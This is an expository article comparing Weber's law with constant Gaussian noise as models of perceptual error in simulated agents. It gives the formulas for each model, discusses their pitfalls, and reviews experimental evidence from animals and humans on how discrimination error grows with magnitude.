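# Weber's Law and Gaussian Noise as Models of Perceptual Error in Simulated Decision-Makers

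## Weber's law and two ways to give an agent perceptual error

Weber's law is the observation that the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer can reliably detect grows in proportion to the stimulus. Someone who can just tell a 41-gram weight from a 40-gram one needs a difference of about 2 grams when the weights are around 80 grams. Psychologists have applied the law to properties such as heaviness, brightness, loudness and number. People who build simulated decision-makers have also used it, because an agent that perceives its options imperfectly needs a rule for how large its errors are.

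Simulations usually use a simpler rule. The programmer adds a random number from a Gaussian (normal, bell-shaped) distribution to every quantity the agent perceives, with the same spread whether the quantity is 1 or 1,000. This differs from Weber's law, under which the spread is proportional to the quantity. Calling the choice "Gaussian noise or Weber's law" is misleading, because "Gaussian" describes only the shape of the distribution, and noise can be Gaussian and also obey Weber's law.

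### Weber's weights and the just noticeable difference

Ernst Heinrich Weber (1795–1878), a German physiologist, studied how finely people can compare weights. In 1834 he reported that the difference they could just detect was a fixed fraction of the weight, about one part in forty, whatever the weight was. Psychologists call that smallest detectable change the just noticeable difference, or JND, and write the law as

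JND = kI

where I is the magnitude of the stimulus and k is a constant, the Weber fraction. For Weber's weights k was about 0.025. Weber himself wrote no equation. As Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law* (2021), recounts, it was Gustav Fechner, Weber's former student, who named the law and gave it its mathematical form in 1860.

The term "just noticeable difference" (JND) is easily misread to mean that smaller differences are imperceptible and observers can only guess at them. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, asked 37 psychology undergraduates and 100 online workers to imagine holding two bags of 3,000 grains of sand, blindfolded, while someone adds a grain to one bag or removes a grain from it. All of the undergraduates and about 97% of the online workers answered that they would be guessing completely. When asked how many grains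 it would take before they could feel a difference, the undergraduates averaged 418 and the online workers 461, after the researchers dropped answers above 1,000.

In modern psychophysics, the share of correct answers rises smoothly from 50% as the difference in weight grows, with no threshold where perception begins. The same weight feels somewhat different each time a person lifts it, so the heavier bag feels heavier on some trials and not on others. For 3,000 grains against 3,001, Sanford and Halberda calculate a success rate of 50.08%, an advantage nobody would notice in daily life. They estimate that telling it from guessing would take on the order of 100,000 trials, though it would take about 1.5 million for the excess to reach two standard errors. By the same calculation, a person comparing 3,000 grains with 3,418, the point where the undergraduates on average imagined that perception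 begins, would already be right about 78% of the time. Sanford and Halberda support the smooth curve with their own earlier experiment, which used a difference large enough to measure. People judging 50 dots against 51 were right 51.3% of the time, a small but real excess over chance.

So the researcher chooses which point on the curve counts as the JND. Here it is the difference that yields 75% correct answers, a common choice in psychology. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, a simulation study of a neural decision model, computes results at two-thirds, 75% and 85%. A stricter criterion gives a larger JND for the same observer, so a Weber fraction is hard to interpret without knowing the criterion used.

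### The two models in code

Let x be the true magnitude of something the agent perceives, and let ε be a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's percept, the noisy value it actually works with, is one of these:

Constant noise: x + σε

Proportional noise: x(1 + wε)

The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the percept at every magnitude, in the units of the quantity (grams, seconds, coins). Under proportional noise, the standard deviation is wx, where w is a pure number and x is the true magnitude. With w = 0.1, an agent is typically off by about 1 when the true magnitude is 10 and by about 100 when it is 1,000. Psychologists also call proportional noise scalar noise or scalar variability.

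A percept is not yet a choice. The agent also needs a decision rule, and the simplest one is to draw a single percept of each option, independently, and take the option with the larger percept. Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015), in *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, used this rule to model rats that had to report which of two lights had flashed more often. Suppose the true magnitudes are a and b, with b the larger. The agent errs when its percept of a comes out above its percept of b. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean b − a and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. Under constant noise that variance is 2σ², and under proportional noise it is w²a² + w²b². The probability of picking the larger option is therefore

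Constant noise: Φ((b − a) / (√2 σ))

Proportional noise: Φ((b − a) / (w√(a² + b²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The proportional version is standard in research on how people estimate numbers of objects without counting. Piantadosi (2015), in *Efficient estimation of Weber's W*, gives it in this form and reads it the same way, as the chance that one normal draw beats another.

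Under constant noise, only the difference b − a matters, so an agent finds it exactly as hard to compare 10 with 11 as 1,000 with 1,001. Under proportional noise, multiplying a and b by the same factor scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so only the ratio b/a matters. Therefore, only the proportional model produces a magnitude effect, meaning that accuracy changes as the options get larger while their absolute difference stays the same.

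Ratio-dependence at every level of accuracy is a somewhat broader claim than Weber's law in the strict sense. Algom reserves the name for the statement about JNDs, and calls the broader idea that physical ratios determine perceived differences the "Weber principle". He thinks many papers confuse the two. A programmer who writes x(1 + wε) assumes the Weber principle, since the entire accuracy curve then scales with magnitude, not just its 75% point.

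The steepness of the curve depends on the noise level. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulates an agent with constant noise that answers "left" or "right" according to a difference in contrast running from −1 to 1. With σ = 0.1 the curve looks almost like a step, and with σ = 0.9 accuracy rises nearly in a straight line. The familiar S shape appears in between. An experimenter who tests a very precise observer with a coarse set of stimuli could easily mistake the near-step curve for a threshold.

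Some programmers code Weber's law as a hard threshold. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built simulated partners with human-like limits to train other agents to share control of a lunar lander with people. Each partner stores the last velocity or tilt it registered and updates it only when the true value has moved by a set fraction, between 4.5% and 8% for tilt and between 7% and 11% for velocity. The partner compares each new value with the stored one, not with the previous frame, so it still registers slow drift once the small changes add up to the threshold.

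This is a workable way to limit an agent's reactions to change, but it produces a different pattern of error. With a threshold of 10%, an agent never registers a change from 10 to 10.5, and it always registers a change from 10 to 11.5 at its exact value. An agent with proportional noise and nearly the same Weber fraction (w = 0.1) picks the larger of 10 and 10.5 about 63% of the time, and the larger of 10 and 11.5 about 84% of the time. Over many choices, the noisy agent gains a little from small differences that the threshold agent ignores, but it also makes mistakes on differences above the threshold, which the threshold agent always gets right.

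### From a Weber fraction to w

Experiments often report Weber fractions, while the code needs w. The two are close but they are not the same number. To convert, set the larger option to a(1 + k), so that it exceeds the smaller one by exactly one JND, and set the probability of a correct choice to 0.75. The value of z at which Φ(z) = 0.75 is about 0.674, and the magnitude a cancels, which leaves

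w = k / (0.674 √(1 + (1 + k)²))

Because a cancels, each value of w corresponds to one value of k at every magnitude, so proportional noise yields Weber's law. For small fractions, w is about 1.05k. Weber's 2.5% gives a w of 0.026, and a Weber fraction of 10% gives 0.0997. The ratio of w to k falls as k grows, and a Weber fraction of 50% corresponds to a w of only 0.41. Above a w of about 1.48 there is no Weber fraction, because the agent's accuracy stays below 75% however much the two magnitudes differ. Under constant noise, the equivalent calculation gives a JND of about 0.95σ at every magnitude, so the JND divided by the magnitude shrinks as the magnitude grows.

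The criterion affects the Weber fraction much more than the conversion does. An agent with w = 0.1 has a Weber fraction of 6.3% if the experimenter defines the JND at two-thirds correct, 10% at three-quarters and 15.9% at 85%.

Papers also differ in what they call the Weber fraction. *Is There a Common Summary Statistical Process*, a study of how people judge the average and variability of a group of pictured items, defines it at 75% correct, as here. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, which concerns the approximate number system (the capacity to estimate quantity without counting), uses the term for w itself. Sanford and Halberda also use it for the width of the underlying distributions, so their figure for weight, 0.117, is a w in the notation used here. Anyone who copies a Weber fraction from a paper into a simulation should check which definition it follows, though for values this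 small, confusing the two causes an error of only a few per cent.

Estimating w from an agent's or a person's choices is easy when w is small and nearly impossible when it is large. When the task is to tell 6 dots from 7, doubling w from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers accuracy from 86% to 71%, which even a short experiment would detect. Doubling w from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy only from 54% to 52%. For this reason, when Piantadosi simulated subjects who gave 50 responses each, the error of the estimates grew with the true value of w. He proposes a statistical prior proportional to 1/w, which favours small values and reduces the scatter of the estimates but introduces a slight bias. Published values of w for very imprecise observers are therefore somewhat suspect, as are simulations whose results depend on one of them.

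### Where the two models meet

Comparing the models requires numbers for σ and w, and there is no neutral way to pick them. The natural approach is to choose a magnitude at which the two agents should be equally noisy and set σ = w times that magnitude. With w = 0.1 and σ = 1 the models match at 10. Faced with 10 and 11, the agent with constant noise is right 76% of the time and the agent with proportional noise 75%. (They are not exactly equal because the proportional agent's percept of 11 has a standard deviation of 1.1.)

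The two models diverge quickly away from 10. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with another column for constant noise matched to the proportional model at 100 instead of 10.

| Options | Constant noise, σ = 1 | Constant noise, σ = 10 | Proportional noise, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 2 | 76 | 53 | almost 100 |
| 10 v 11 | 76 | 53 | 75 |
| 100 v 101 | 76 | 53 | 53 |
| 100 v 110 | almost 100 | 76 | 75 |

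For 100 against 101, the constant-noise agent with σ = 1 does as well as it did at 10 against 11, while the proportional agent is barely better than chance. Widening the gap to 10 restores the original ratio and returns the proportional agent to 75%, while the constant-noise agent almost never errs. The proportional agent looks worse in these rows because the agents were matched at 10 and tested at 100. If they are matched at 100 instead (σ = 10 for the constant-noise agent), the proportional agent is not appreciably worse in any row and is far better on small quantities.

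If a modeller swaps one error model for the other and the agent's behaviour changes, the cause may be the growth in error with magnitude or just more error overall. Matching the two models' error at the middle of the range of magnitudes the agent will meet is a reasonable default. Repeating the comparison at several match points is better, since a result that appears at only one of them probably reflects the total amount of noise. The models can also be matched on average error across a whole data set. *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026), which tests methods for recovering equations from synthetic biological data, adjusts its noise coefficient numerically until the average percentage error reaches a target. It leaves out densities below 0.001, where percentage error would become very large.

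Its noise term, ωu^γ ε, is also convenient to code because it covers both models. Here u is the true value and ω sets the overall noise level. The noise is constant when γ is 0 and proportional to u when γ is 1. Values in between make the spread grow more slowly than the magnitude, as in some measurements. A modeller can therefore vary γ gradually and see where a result appears or disappears.

Proportional noise shrinks toward zero as x does, so the agent with w = 0.1 separates 0.010 from 0.011 as well as it separates 10 from 11, which no sense organ does. Simmons and colleagues set a minimum for the thresholds in their lander because a strictly proportional rule would have given the simulated partners superhuman acuity just as the craft slowed for touchdown. The equivalent fix for a noise model is to add a constant to the standard deviation, making it σ₀ + wx. The agent then behaves roughly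 like a constant-noise agent near zero and like a proportional one far above it. Scott and colleagues fitted a version of this model to their rats' data.

### Percepts below zero

A normal distribution has no lower limit, so both models can produce a negative perceived weight or number of dots. Under constant noise, this happens mostly at small magnitudes. Under proportional noise, the probability is 1 − Φ(1/w) at every magnitude, because the standard deviation is w times the mean. For w = 0.1, zero lies ten standard deviations below the mean, so a simulation will practically never produce a negative percept. About 2.3% of draws are negative for w = 0.5, and about 16% for w = 1.

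Negative percepts do little harm when the agent only compares two options, since it can rank −3 below 5 as well as it can rank 3 below 5. They cause trouble when the program takes a logarithm or square root of the percept, or divides by it. They also limit accuracy in a way that a modeller may not expect. If one option is zero, its percept under proportional noise is exactly zero, so the agent errs whenever its percept of the other option is negative, and making the other option larger does not reduce the error rate. An agent with w = 0.5 will choose zero over a positive amount 2.3% of the time, whether that amount is 5 or 5,000. Scott and colleagues derive this minimum error rate and point out that it yields mistakes on the easiest trials without an extra parameter for inattention. Under constant noise such mistakes vanish as the difference grows, so modellers who want them have to add them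 separately. The agent in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* has a parameter for this, which randomises the action after the decision.

The quickest way to remove negative percepts is to clip them to zero, as the paper on equation learning does with its densities. Clipping raises the average percept by 0.4% when w = 0.5 and by 8% when w = 1. It also creates ties when both percepts are clipped, so the program needs a rule for breaking them. Discarding negative draws and drawing again avoids these ties but raises the average more, by 3% and 29% in the same two cases.

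A cleaner solution is to multiply x by a random factor that is always positive. The usual choice is a lognormal factor, a variable whose logarithm is normal. *Weber's Law Doesn't Imply Concave Representations or Concave Judgments* (2017) works through this version and shows that it gives a JND exactly proportional to the magnitude, at whatever accuracy one chooses to define it. If s is the standard deviation of the factor's logarithm, the agent picks the larger option with probability

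Φ(ln(b/a) / (√2 s))

(The 2017 derivation mistakenly has 2s² in the denominator. It should be √2 s, the standard deviation of the difference between two independent errors.) For small errors, s and w are practically interchangeable, and with s = 0.1 the agent is again right about 75% of the time on 10 against 11. The versions diverge when errors are large. With w = 0.5 and a lognormal factor of the same relative spread, the normal version is right 81% of the time on 1 against 2, and the lognormal version 85%. The lognormal agent also lacks the limit on accuracy just described, as its success rate approaches 100% when the ratio becomes extreme.

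If the logarithm of the lognormal factor has mean zero, the factor's median is 1 but its mean is higher, by about 13% when s = 0.5. This does not affect a single comparison between two options, because both percepts shift by the same factor. However, an agent that averages many percepts to learn each option's payoff will overestimate every payoff unless the programmer sets the mean of the logarithm to −s²/2. The logarithm of a lognormal percept is ln x plus Gaussian noise of constant variance, which is the model known as logarithmic encoding, so simple choices between two options cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

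### Proportional to what?

Proportional noise assumes a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity. Weight, duration, length and number have one, but the Celsius scale does not. An agent with w = 0.1 is right 75% of the time when it compares 10°C with 11°C, but only 51% of the time when the code expresses the same temperatures in kelvins, as about 283 and 284. Constant noise avoids this problem because moving the zero does not change the differences between values.

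Angles raise a similar difficulty. The study of pictured items reports a Weber fraction for size but a plain JND for orientation, and it is hard to see what a fraction of an orientation would mean. Simmons and colleagues apply a Weber fraction to tilt, but they can measure tilt from zero at the lander's upright position.

For simulated decision-makers, the important case is utility. In expected utility theory, an agent assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The theory fixes neither the zero nor the unit of the scale, so adding 100 to every utility, or multiplying every utility by 10, leaves each choice unchanged. Once the agent perceives utilities with error, some of these changes affect its choices. For example, when two options have utilities 10 and 11, a proportional agent with w = 0.1 chooses correctly 75% of the time. Adding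 100 to both utilities lowers this to 53%, because the ratio of 111 to 110 is much closer to one, while a constant-noise agent with σ = 1 stays at 76%. Multiplying the original utilities by 10 instead does not affect the proportional agent, but it raises the constant-noise agent from 76% to almost 100% unless the programmer rescales σ as well.

So each error model depends on a choice that the theory leaves open. Constant noise depends on the unit, which is fairly benign, since one can always restate σ in the new unit. The dependence of proportional noise on the zero is worse, because no change to w will correct for a new zero across all pairs of options at once. When utilities run from negative to positive, proportional noise also has the odd effect that the agent perceives only outcomes at exactly zero without error.

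Applying the noise earlier usually avoids this problem. An agent can misperceive grams of food or seconds of delay, which have true zeros, and then compute utilities from the noisy percepts. Adding 100 to every utility then doesn't change its choices. Money is still a problem because it has more than one plausible zero. When choosing between gains of $11 and $10, the agent with w = 0.1 is right 75% of the time. If it has $1,000 in the bank and perceives total wealth instead, it compares $1,011 with $1,010 and is right 50.3% of the time.

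## How measured errors grow with magnitude in animals and people

The main evidence for proportional noise comes from discrimination experiments, in which an animal or a person chooses between two stimuli that differ in size, intensity or number. On average, errors in these experiments grow roughly in proportion to magnitude. But results differ so much between species, senses and tasks that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

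### An exponent for the magnitude effect

Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025), in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, pooled experiments on animals to find out how strong the magnitude effect usually is. They model the difference an animal perceives between two stimuli as

perceived difference = ΔI / I^k

where ΔI is the absolute difference between the stimuli, I is their average, and k is an exponent to estimate from the animal's choices. When k = 0, I^k equals 1 and only the absolute difference matters, as under constant noise. When k = 1, the formula gives the difference relative to the magnitude, which is Weber's law.

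When k is between 0 and 1, discrimination gets harder as stimuli grow, but less so than under Weber's law. Psychologists call this the near miss to Weber's law. When k is above 1, discrimination worsens faster than the law predicts, which is the "opposite miss". A negative k would mean that the animal gets better at detecting a given difference as stimuli grow.

Worsley and colleagues illustrate the effect with two pairs of fish. One pair measures 6 and 8 cm and the other 13 and 15 cm, so the fish in each pair differ by 2 cm, but the average length doubles from 7 to 14 cm. Doubling the average divides the perceived difference by 2^k. An observer with k = 0 finds the fish equally easy to tell apart in both pairs. For k = 1, the difference in the longer pair seems half as large as in the shorter pair, and for k = 2 it seems a quarter as large.

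The exponent k is approximately equal to γ in the adjustable noise term ωu^γ ε. If an agent's percepts have a standard deviation of ωx^γ, its accuracy in comparing two similar options depends on ΔI divided by about √2 ωI^γ. A modeller can therefore use an animal's measured k as an approximate value for γ, though the approximation gets worse when one option is several times larger than the other.

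### Forty estimates from 29 species

Worsley and colleagues screened 3,780 studies for experiments in which non-human animals chose between stimuli on a scale with a true zero. This ruled out hue and angle, which have no true zero and are therefore awkward to model with proportional noise. Eighty studies qualified, and the researchers could get data for 57 of them, for a total of 77 data sets. For each data set, they searched for the value of k that best predicted the animals' choices.

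Nearly half of the data sets gave no usable estimate of k. In 24 the search did not converge on a value, in eight the 95% confidence interval was wider than 3, and in five the diagnostic plots showed a problem with the fit. That left 40 estimates from 34 studies, covering 29 species from roundworms to chimpanzees.

The mean k was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.29. This is very close to Weber's law and clearly excludes zero. The individual estimates are much less tidy:

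| Result | Number of estimates |
|---|---|
| Consistent with Weber's law (k = 1) and different from 0 | 13 |
| Near miss (k between 0 and 1) | 8 |
| Opposite miss (k above 1) | 10 |
| Reversed (k below 0) | 3 |
| Not distinguishable from 0 | 6 |

So k differed significantly from zero in 34 of the 40 data sets, but also from 1 in at least 21. The 13 data sets in the first row have confidence intervals that include 1, which is weaker evidence than showing that k is close to 1. Since Worsley and colleagues accepted intervals up to 3 wide, some of these data sets may also be compatible with a k far from 1 in the opposite direction.

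The estimates vary far too much for sampling error to explain. In a simple version of the analysis, which put the mean k at 0.85, true differences in k accounted for 99.89% of the variation. Worsley and colleagues tested whether these differences depended on the sense the animal used, the task (picking the larger stimulus or merely noticing a difference), the type of response (innate or trained), or whether the original study mentioned Weber's law. None of these had a significant effect, and closely related species were no more alike than distant ones.

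In their final model, species explains 2.4% of the variance and study 0.4%, leaving 97.2% unexplained. That last figure seems unreliable because it comes from a residual variance of 27, a standard deviation of more than 5, whereas the estimates they plot all lie between about −2 and 3. The broader conclusion still holds, since the table above shows the disagreement directly and nothing they tested accounts for it.

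The confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.29 describes the average over species, so it understates the uncertainty for someone simulating a single species, such as a hummingbird. The 95% range for a new species in a new study runs from about −0.8 to 2.7, counting only the variance that Worsley and colleagues attribute to species and study. This range includes constant noise, Weber's law and a large departure from Weber's law in the direction opposite to constant noise.

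The choice of studies could also have pushed the mean towards 1. Twelve of the 40 estimates came from studies listed in *Psychophysics and the Evolution of Behavior*, a 2014 review by Akre and Johnsen that gathered demonstrations of Weber's law in many species. If experimenters publish more readily when the law holds, a sample like this will make the law look more accurate than it is. Worsley and colleagues found little sign of this bias. In studies that did not mention the law, k was 0.39 lower, but the interval around that difference runs from −0.99 to 0.21, so the data are compatible with either no bias or a fairly large one. Selective publication usually leads imprecise studies to report systematically larger effects, and the imprecise studies in this sample did not.

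Their formula is also limited because it allows discrimination only to improve or only to deteriorate as magnitude rises. In one of the data sets, on time perception, discrimination was best at intermediate durations and worse at shorter and longer ones. An exponent fitted to such data depends on which durations the experimenter used.

### Bats, bees and sugar water

Two species of nectar-feeding animals can perform very differently on the same task. Nachev, Stich and Winter (2013), in *Weber's Law, the Magnitude Effect and Discrimination of Sugar Concentrations*, housed six Pallas's long-tongued bats individually, each with two artificial feeders. One feeder gave a solution of 20% sugar by weight, and the other gave a concentration that varied between tests from 8% to 50%. Each night the apparatus first made the bat alternate between the feeders for 100 visits, so that it sampled both equally.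 The researchers then recorded its next 100 visits, when it could choose freely. They ran every test on two nights and swapped the feeders in between, in case a bat preferred one side.

The experiment included matched pairs of concentrations with the same ratio, such as 13.3% against 20% and 20% against 30%. Under Weber's law, a bat should do equally well on both. But the bats' accuracy improved more slowly with the relative difference for concentrations above 20% than for those below it. The best-fitting exponent was greater than 1 in all six bats and averaged 2.44. In four of the six, the model with a free exponent fitted significantly better than Weber's law.

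Nachev and colleagues then reanalysed published data from other nectar feeders. The exponent was 2.09 for hummingbirds, 1.43 for Commissaris's long-tongued bat, and close to zero for bees. The last two columns of the table below give the difference in concentration, in percentage points, at which the animal's accuracy is halfway between chance and its best performance. These values are calculated from the fitted curves, for which the researchers rounded the exponents to 2 for Pallas's bat and 0.3 for the bees.

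| Animal | Exponent (95% interval) | Difference needed around 15% sugar | Difference needed around 35% sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallas's long-tongued bat | 2.39 (1.81 to 2.99) | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Honeybee | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.43) | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Bumblebee | −0.04 (−0.51 to 0.55) | 5.2 | 6.7 |

Going from 15% to 35% sugar multiplies the concentration by 2.3, and under Weber's law the difference needed to tell two concentrations apart would grow by the same factor. It grows by a factor of 5.4 for the bat and only 1.3 for the honeybee. As a result, the bat discriminates much better than either bee with dilute nectar and worse than both with concentrated nectar. Proportional noise would be wrong for all three animals, and would understate the growth in error for the bat and overstate it for the honeybee.

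Worsley and colleagues cite these bees as animals that compare sugar concentrations by their absolute difference alone. This is a good approximation, but the honeybee shows a small magnitude effect, since its interval excludes zero. The effect seems to come from very dilute solutions, because the honeybee exponent also fell to zero when Nachev and colleagues removed the sessions with concentrations below 10%. The bumblebee experiments covered only concentrations from 15% to 50%, so they could not have detected an effect confined to weaker solutions.

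### Choices mix motivation with perception

Worsley and colleagues consider it an important limitation of their analysis that all of their data are choices, which depend on what an animal stands to gain or lose as well as on what it perceives. For example, a bat that visits the weaker feeder may have failed to taste the difference, or it may have tasted it and gone back to check whether the weaker feeder had improved. An animal in a hurry may also accept more mistakes to choose faster.

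Animals may explore more when food is rich, since they then give up little by visiting the worse feeder. An animal whose perceptual noise is constant would then make more mistakes at high magnitudes, and an experimenter who fitted k to its choices would find a magnitude effect unrelated to perception. If animals explored equally often at every magnitude, exploration would only add noise to the estimates of k.

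Nachev and colleagues used data from wild Commissaris's bats to test whether plentiful sugar encourages lapses, which are visits an animal makes without regard to the concentrations. If it did, the bats should have lapsed least when the feeders offered 5% and 10% sugar, the poorest combination. Instead, their lapse rate was highest there, at 20% of visits. It was 10% when the feeders offered 15% and 30% sugar, and 4% when they offered 5% and 20%. The researchers conclude that perception is a more likely explanation of the magnitude effect than exploration, though they don't rule out exploration. Estimated lapse rates for the five groups of nectar feeders ranged from 6% to 25%, compared with 0 to 10% in typical studies of people.

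If the simulated agent only has to choose as the animal does, k can represent perception and motivation together. But if the agent also has its own rule for exploring, using a k estimated from choices may count exploration twice.

### How people's number estimates scatter

People can report a number directly, so experimenters don't have to infer everything from choices. In a typical experiment, people see a cloud of dots too briefly to count them, then say how many they think there were. If the answers show scalar variability, their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is the same for every number of dots shown.

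In *Similarly oriented objects appear more numerous*, a study of how the arrangement of objects affects their apparent number, the answers of 33 participants had a standard deviation of 2.1 for 10 items, 3.2 for 16 and 4.8 for 32. The coefficient of variation stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 for every number from 10 to 32. It was lower for 8 items, at 0.16, perhaps because some people counted them.

The participants also underestimated large arrays, giving 25.1 on average for 32 items. The spread of their answers therefore fell from 21% at 10 items to 15% at 32 when measured against the true number instead of the average answer. An agent with noise proportional to the true number would scatter its answers too widely for large arrays, unless the modeller also made it underestimate them. This is a problem only when simulating estimates. When the agent has to say which of two arrays is larger, underestimation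 reduces both the distance between the average answers and their spread, so its accuracy still depends on the ratio of the two numbers.

Judgements of time can behave the same way. In *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered*, twenty people compared the durations of vibrations on the skin. Their JND was 73 milliseconds for a 500-millisecond vibration, 124 milliseconds for a 1,000-millisecond one and 194 milliseconds for a 1,500-millisecond one, always between 12% and 15% of the duration.

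Pigeons' judgements of number also fit the law. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, trained the birds to match a display, after a delay, to another with the same number of items. The birds were less precise for larger numbers, but on a logarithmic scale their precision was the same for all numbers, as one would expect if k were 1.

Some of the classic evidence for scalar variability is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?* (Testolin and McClelland, 2020) reanalysed two studies often cited as evidence for it. In one, from 1971, two rats had to press a lever at least 4, 8, 16 or 24 times before pressing another one. A well-known paper had presented the second rat's data as a clear example of a constant coefficient of variation. When Testolin and McClelland let the standard deviation grow as a power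 of the mean, the best exponents were 0.48 for one rat and 0.55 for the other. The standard deviation therefore grew roughly with the square root of the mean, as it does when each press adds a small, independent error to a running total.

The other study asked people to estimate between 10 and 80 dots, and the coefficient of variation fell from 0.28 at 30 dots to 0.11 at 80. Part of this decline is an artefact, because participants could not answer above 80, which limited how far they could overestimate. Testolin and McClelland simulated this limit and found that it could not explain the whole decline if the underlying variability was scalar throughout. The data fitted better if people switched to judging density once the dots became crowded. They also examined an older experiment, where the exponent was 0.85. People in that experiment compared displays instead of estimating them, so the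 artefact could not arise.

They think the growth of error depends on the task and the stimuli, with several mechanisms contributing. They do not claim that scalar variability is a myth, and they cite other experiments that fit it well. The exponents they report for people range from about 0.7 to 1, a much narrower spread than Worsley and colleagues found in animals, but these exponents cover only one kind of judgement.

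Researchers usually calculate w by assuming that noise is proportional to magnitude, so most published values cannot be used to test whether w stays the same as magnitude grows. For example, Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, estimated w for 33 species of birds and mammals from the choices of 672 animals, using a model that gives the number n a standard deviation of wn. Their estimates are still useful for comparing the precision of different species.

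### Loudness and very weak stimuli

The near miss got its name from research on hearing. *The Dynamic Range Paradox*, which models how people detect changes in sound intensity, contrasts two classic data sets that each cover more than 90 decibels. The JND is a roughly constant fraction of the intensity for noise, but for pure tones the fraction falls steadily as the tone gets louder. Nachev and colleagues give 0.9 as the typical exponent.

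The near miss to Weber's law becomes a large deviation over the range of human hearing. With an exponent of 0.9, a tenfold increase in intensity (10 decibels) raises the JND by a factor of 7.9 instead of 10, so the Weber fraction falls by about a fifth. Over 80 decibels, the intensity grows by a factor of 100 million and the Weber fraction falls to about a sixth of its initial value. A simulation can therefore ignore the deviation if its intensities span one or two powers of ten, but not if they span eight.

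*Tuning of Human Modulation Filters Is Carrier-Frequency Dependent*, another hearing study, reports that the near miss holds for continuous 1,000-hertz tones up to 85 decibels. For tones that switch on and off, the steady improvement no longer holds above 90 decibels. In some experiments with background noise, the near miss is less clear or absent.

An exponent other than 1 also depends on the scale the experimenter uses to measure the stimulus. The intensity of a sound is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so if the JND grows as the 0.9 power of intensity, it grows as the 0.8 power of amplitude for the same listener and sounds. An exponent of 1, as in Weber's law, is the same on both scales. Anyone who uses an exponent from a paper therefore needs to use the paper's scale too.

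Weber's law fails for nearly everyone when stimuli are faint. *Uncertainty about amplitude eliminates negative masking in a pure-tone amplitude discrimination experiment* states the law only for tones above the absolute threshold, the faintest level a listener can detect. According to *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, Fechner had already allowed for this by proposing a generalised form in which the JND is kI plus a constant (here k is the Weber fraction, not the exponent). This form corresponds to noise with standard deviation σ₀ + wx.

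With this kind of noise, the exponent changes with magnitude x and equals wx / (σ₀ + wx). For σ₀ = 1 and w = 0.1, this is 0.09 at a magnitude of 1, 0.5 at 10 and 0.91 at 100. Two experimenters could therefore test the same observer, one with weak stimuli and one with strong ones, and correctly report exponents of 0.1 and 0.9. Differences in stimulus range may account for some of the disagreement between the animal studies, although Worsley and colleagues did not test the effect of range. These differences do not explain the honeybee result, because the bees' exponent rose rather than fell when the analysis included weak solutions.

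The constant is small in the vibration experiment. The straight line that best fits the JNDs has a slope of 12.2% and an intercept of 7 milliseconds, which hardly matters for vibrations of a second or more. If the same line held at 50 milliseconds, well below the durations in the experiment, the JND would be about 13 milliseconds, or 27% of the duration.

### Noise that depends on the range of numbers

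All of these models, including the one with an adjustable exponent, assume that an observer's error for a given stimulus is fixed. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, found that it depends on what other stimuli the observer expects. They showed 36 people clouds of dots for half a second and asked how many dots there were. The numbers ranged from 50 to 70, 40 to 80 or 30 to 90, depending on the condition, and averaged 60 in each. The participants knew the range in advance and earned more for closer estimates.

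The table shows how widely their answers scattered when the display contained exactly 60 dots:

| Range | Width of range | Standard deviation of answers | As a share of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 20 | 4.2 | 7% |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 6.8 | 11% |
| 30 to 90 | 60 | 8.4 | 14% |

Tripling the width of the range doubled the error for the same 60 dots. The measured standard deviations grow roughly as the 0.63 power of the width. Part of that growth comes from the slider people used to answer, which ended where the range ended, so a narrower range left less room for error. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford accounted for this in their model and estimated an exponent of 0.48 for the internal noise, so the noise grows approximately with the square root of the width.

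A reviewer of *Endogenous Precision of the Number Sense* objected that the slider might be responsible for the whole effect. Simulated people who perceived the dots perfectly but moved the slider inaccurately produced a similar pattern. The researchers replied that a model of this kind fit their data much worse than their own model did. They also pointed to a related experiment in which the slider always ran from 25 to 95 and the variance of the answers still rose in proportion to the width. The second reply seems more convincing to me because it removes the suspected cause instead of modelling it.

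Within each range, the answers did not show scalar variability, since their standard deviation was largest near 60 and smaller towards both ends. But the ends of the slider reduce the scatter near them, so this pattern does not prove that the internal noise was the same for every number. A model with logarithmic encoding, in which precision declines as numbers grow, fitted the estimates clearly better than one with equal precision for all numbers. The researchers calculate that the logarithmic model describes about 88% of people better.

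The discrimination task in *Endogenous precision of the number sense* gave a different exponent. Participants saw five red and five blue numerals in alternation, each for half a second, and chose the colour with the higher average. The numerals ranged from 35 to 65 for 31 people and from 10 to 90 for another 32. The difference between the averages at which people chose correctly 90% of the time was 7 in the narrow range and about 12.6 in the wide one, an increase by a factor of 1.8 for a range 2.7 times as wide. Across all the choices, noise proportional to the 3/4 power of the range's width fitted best. The same exponent also gave the best fit to an existing data set of choices between a gamble and a sure amount of money.

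Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain both exponents as a compromise between earning more and using less neural effort. There is good evidence that noise grows more slowly than the range, since this pattern appears in all three data sets. The evidence that the observer's goal changes the exponent is weaker, because the two tasks also differed in their stimuli, dots in one and numerals in the other, and the discrimination task had only two ranges. An earlier study by other researchers compared two discrimination tasks with different rewards and found no change in how people encoded the numbers.

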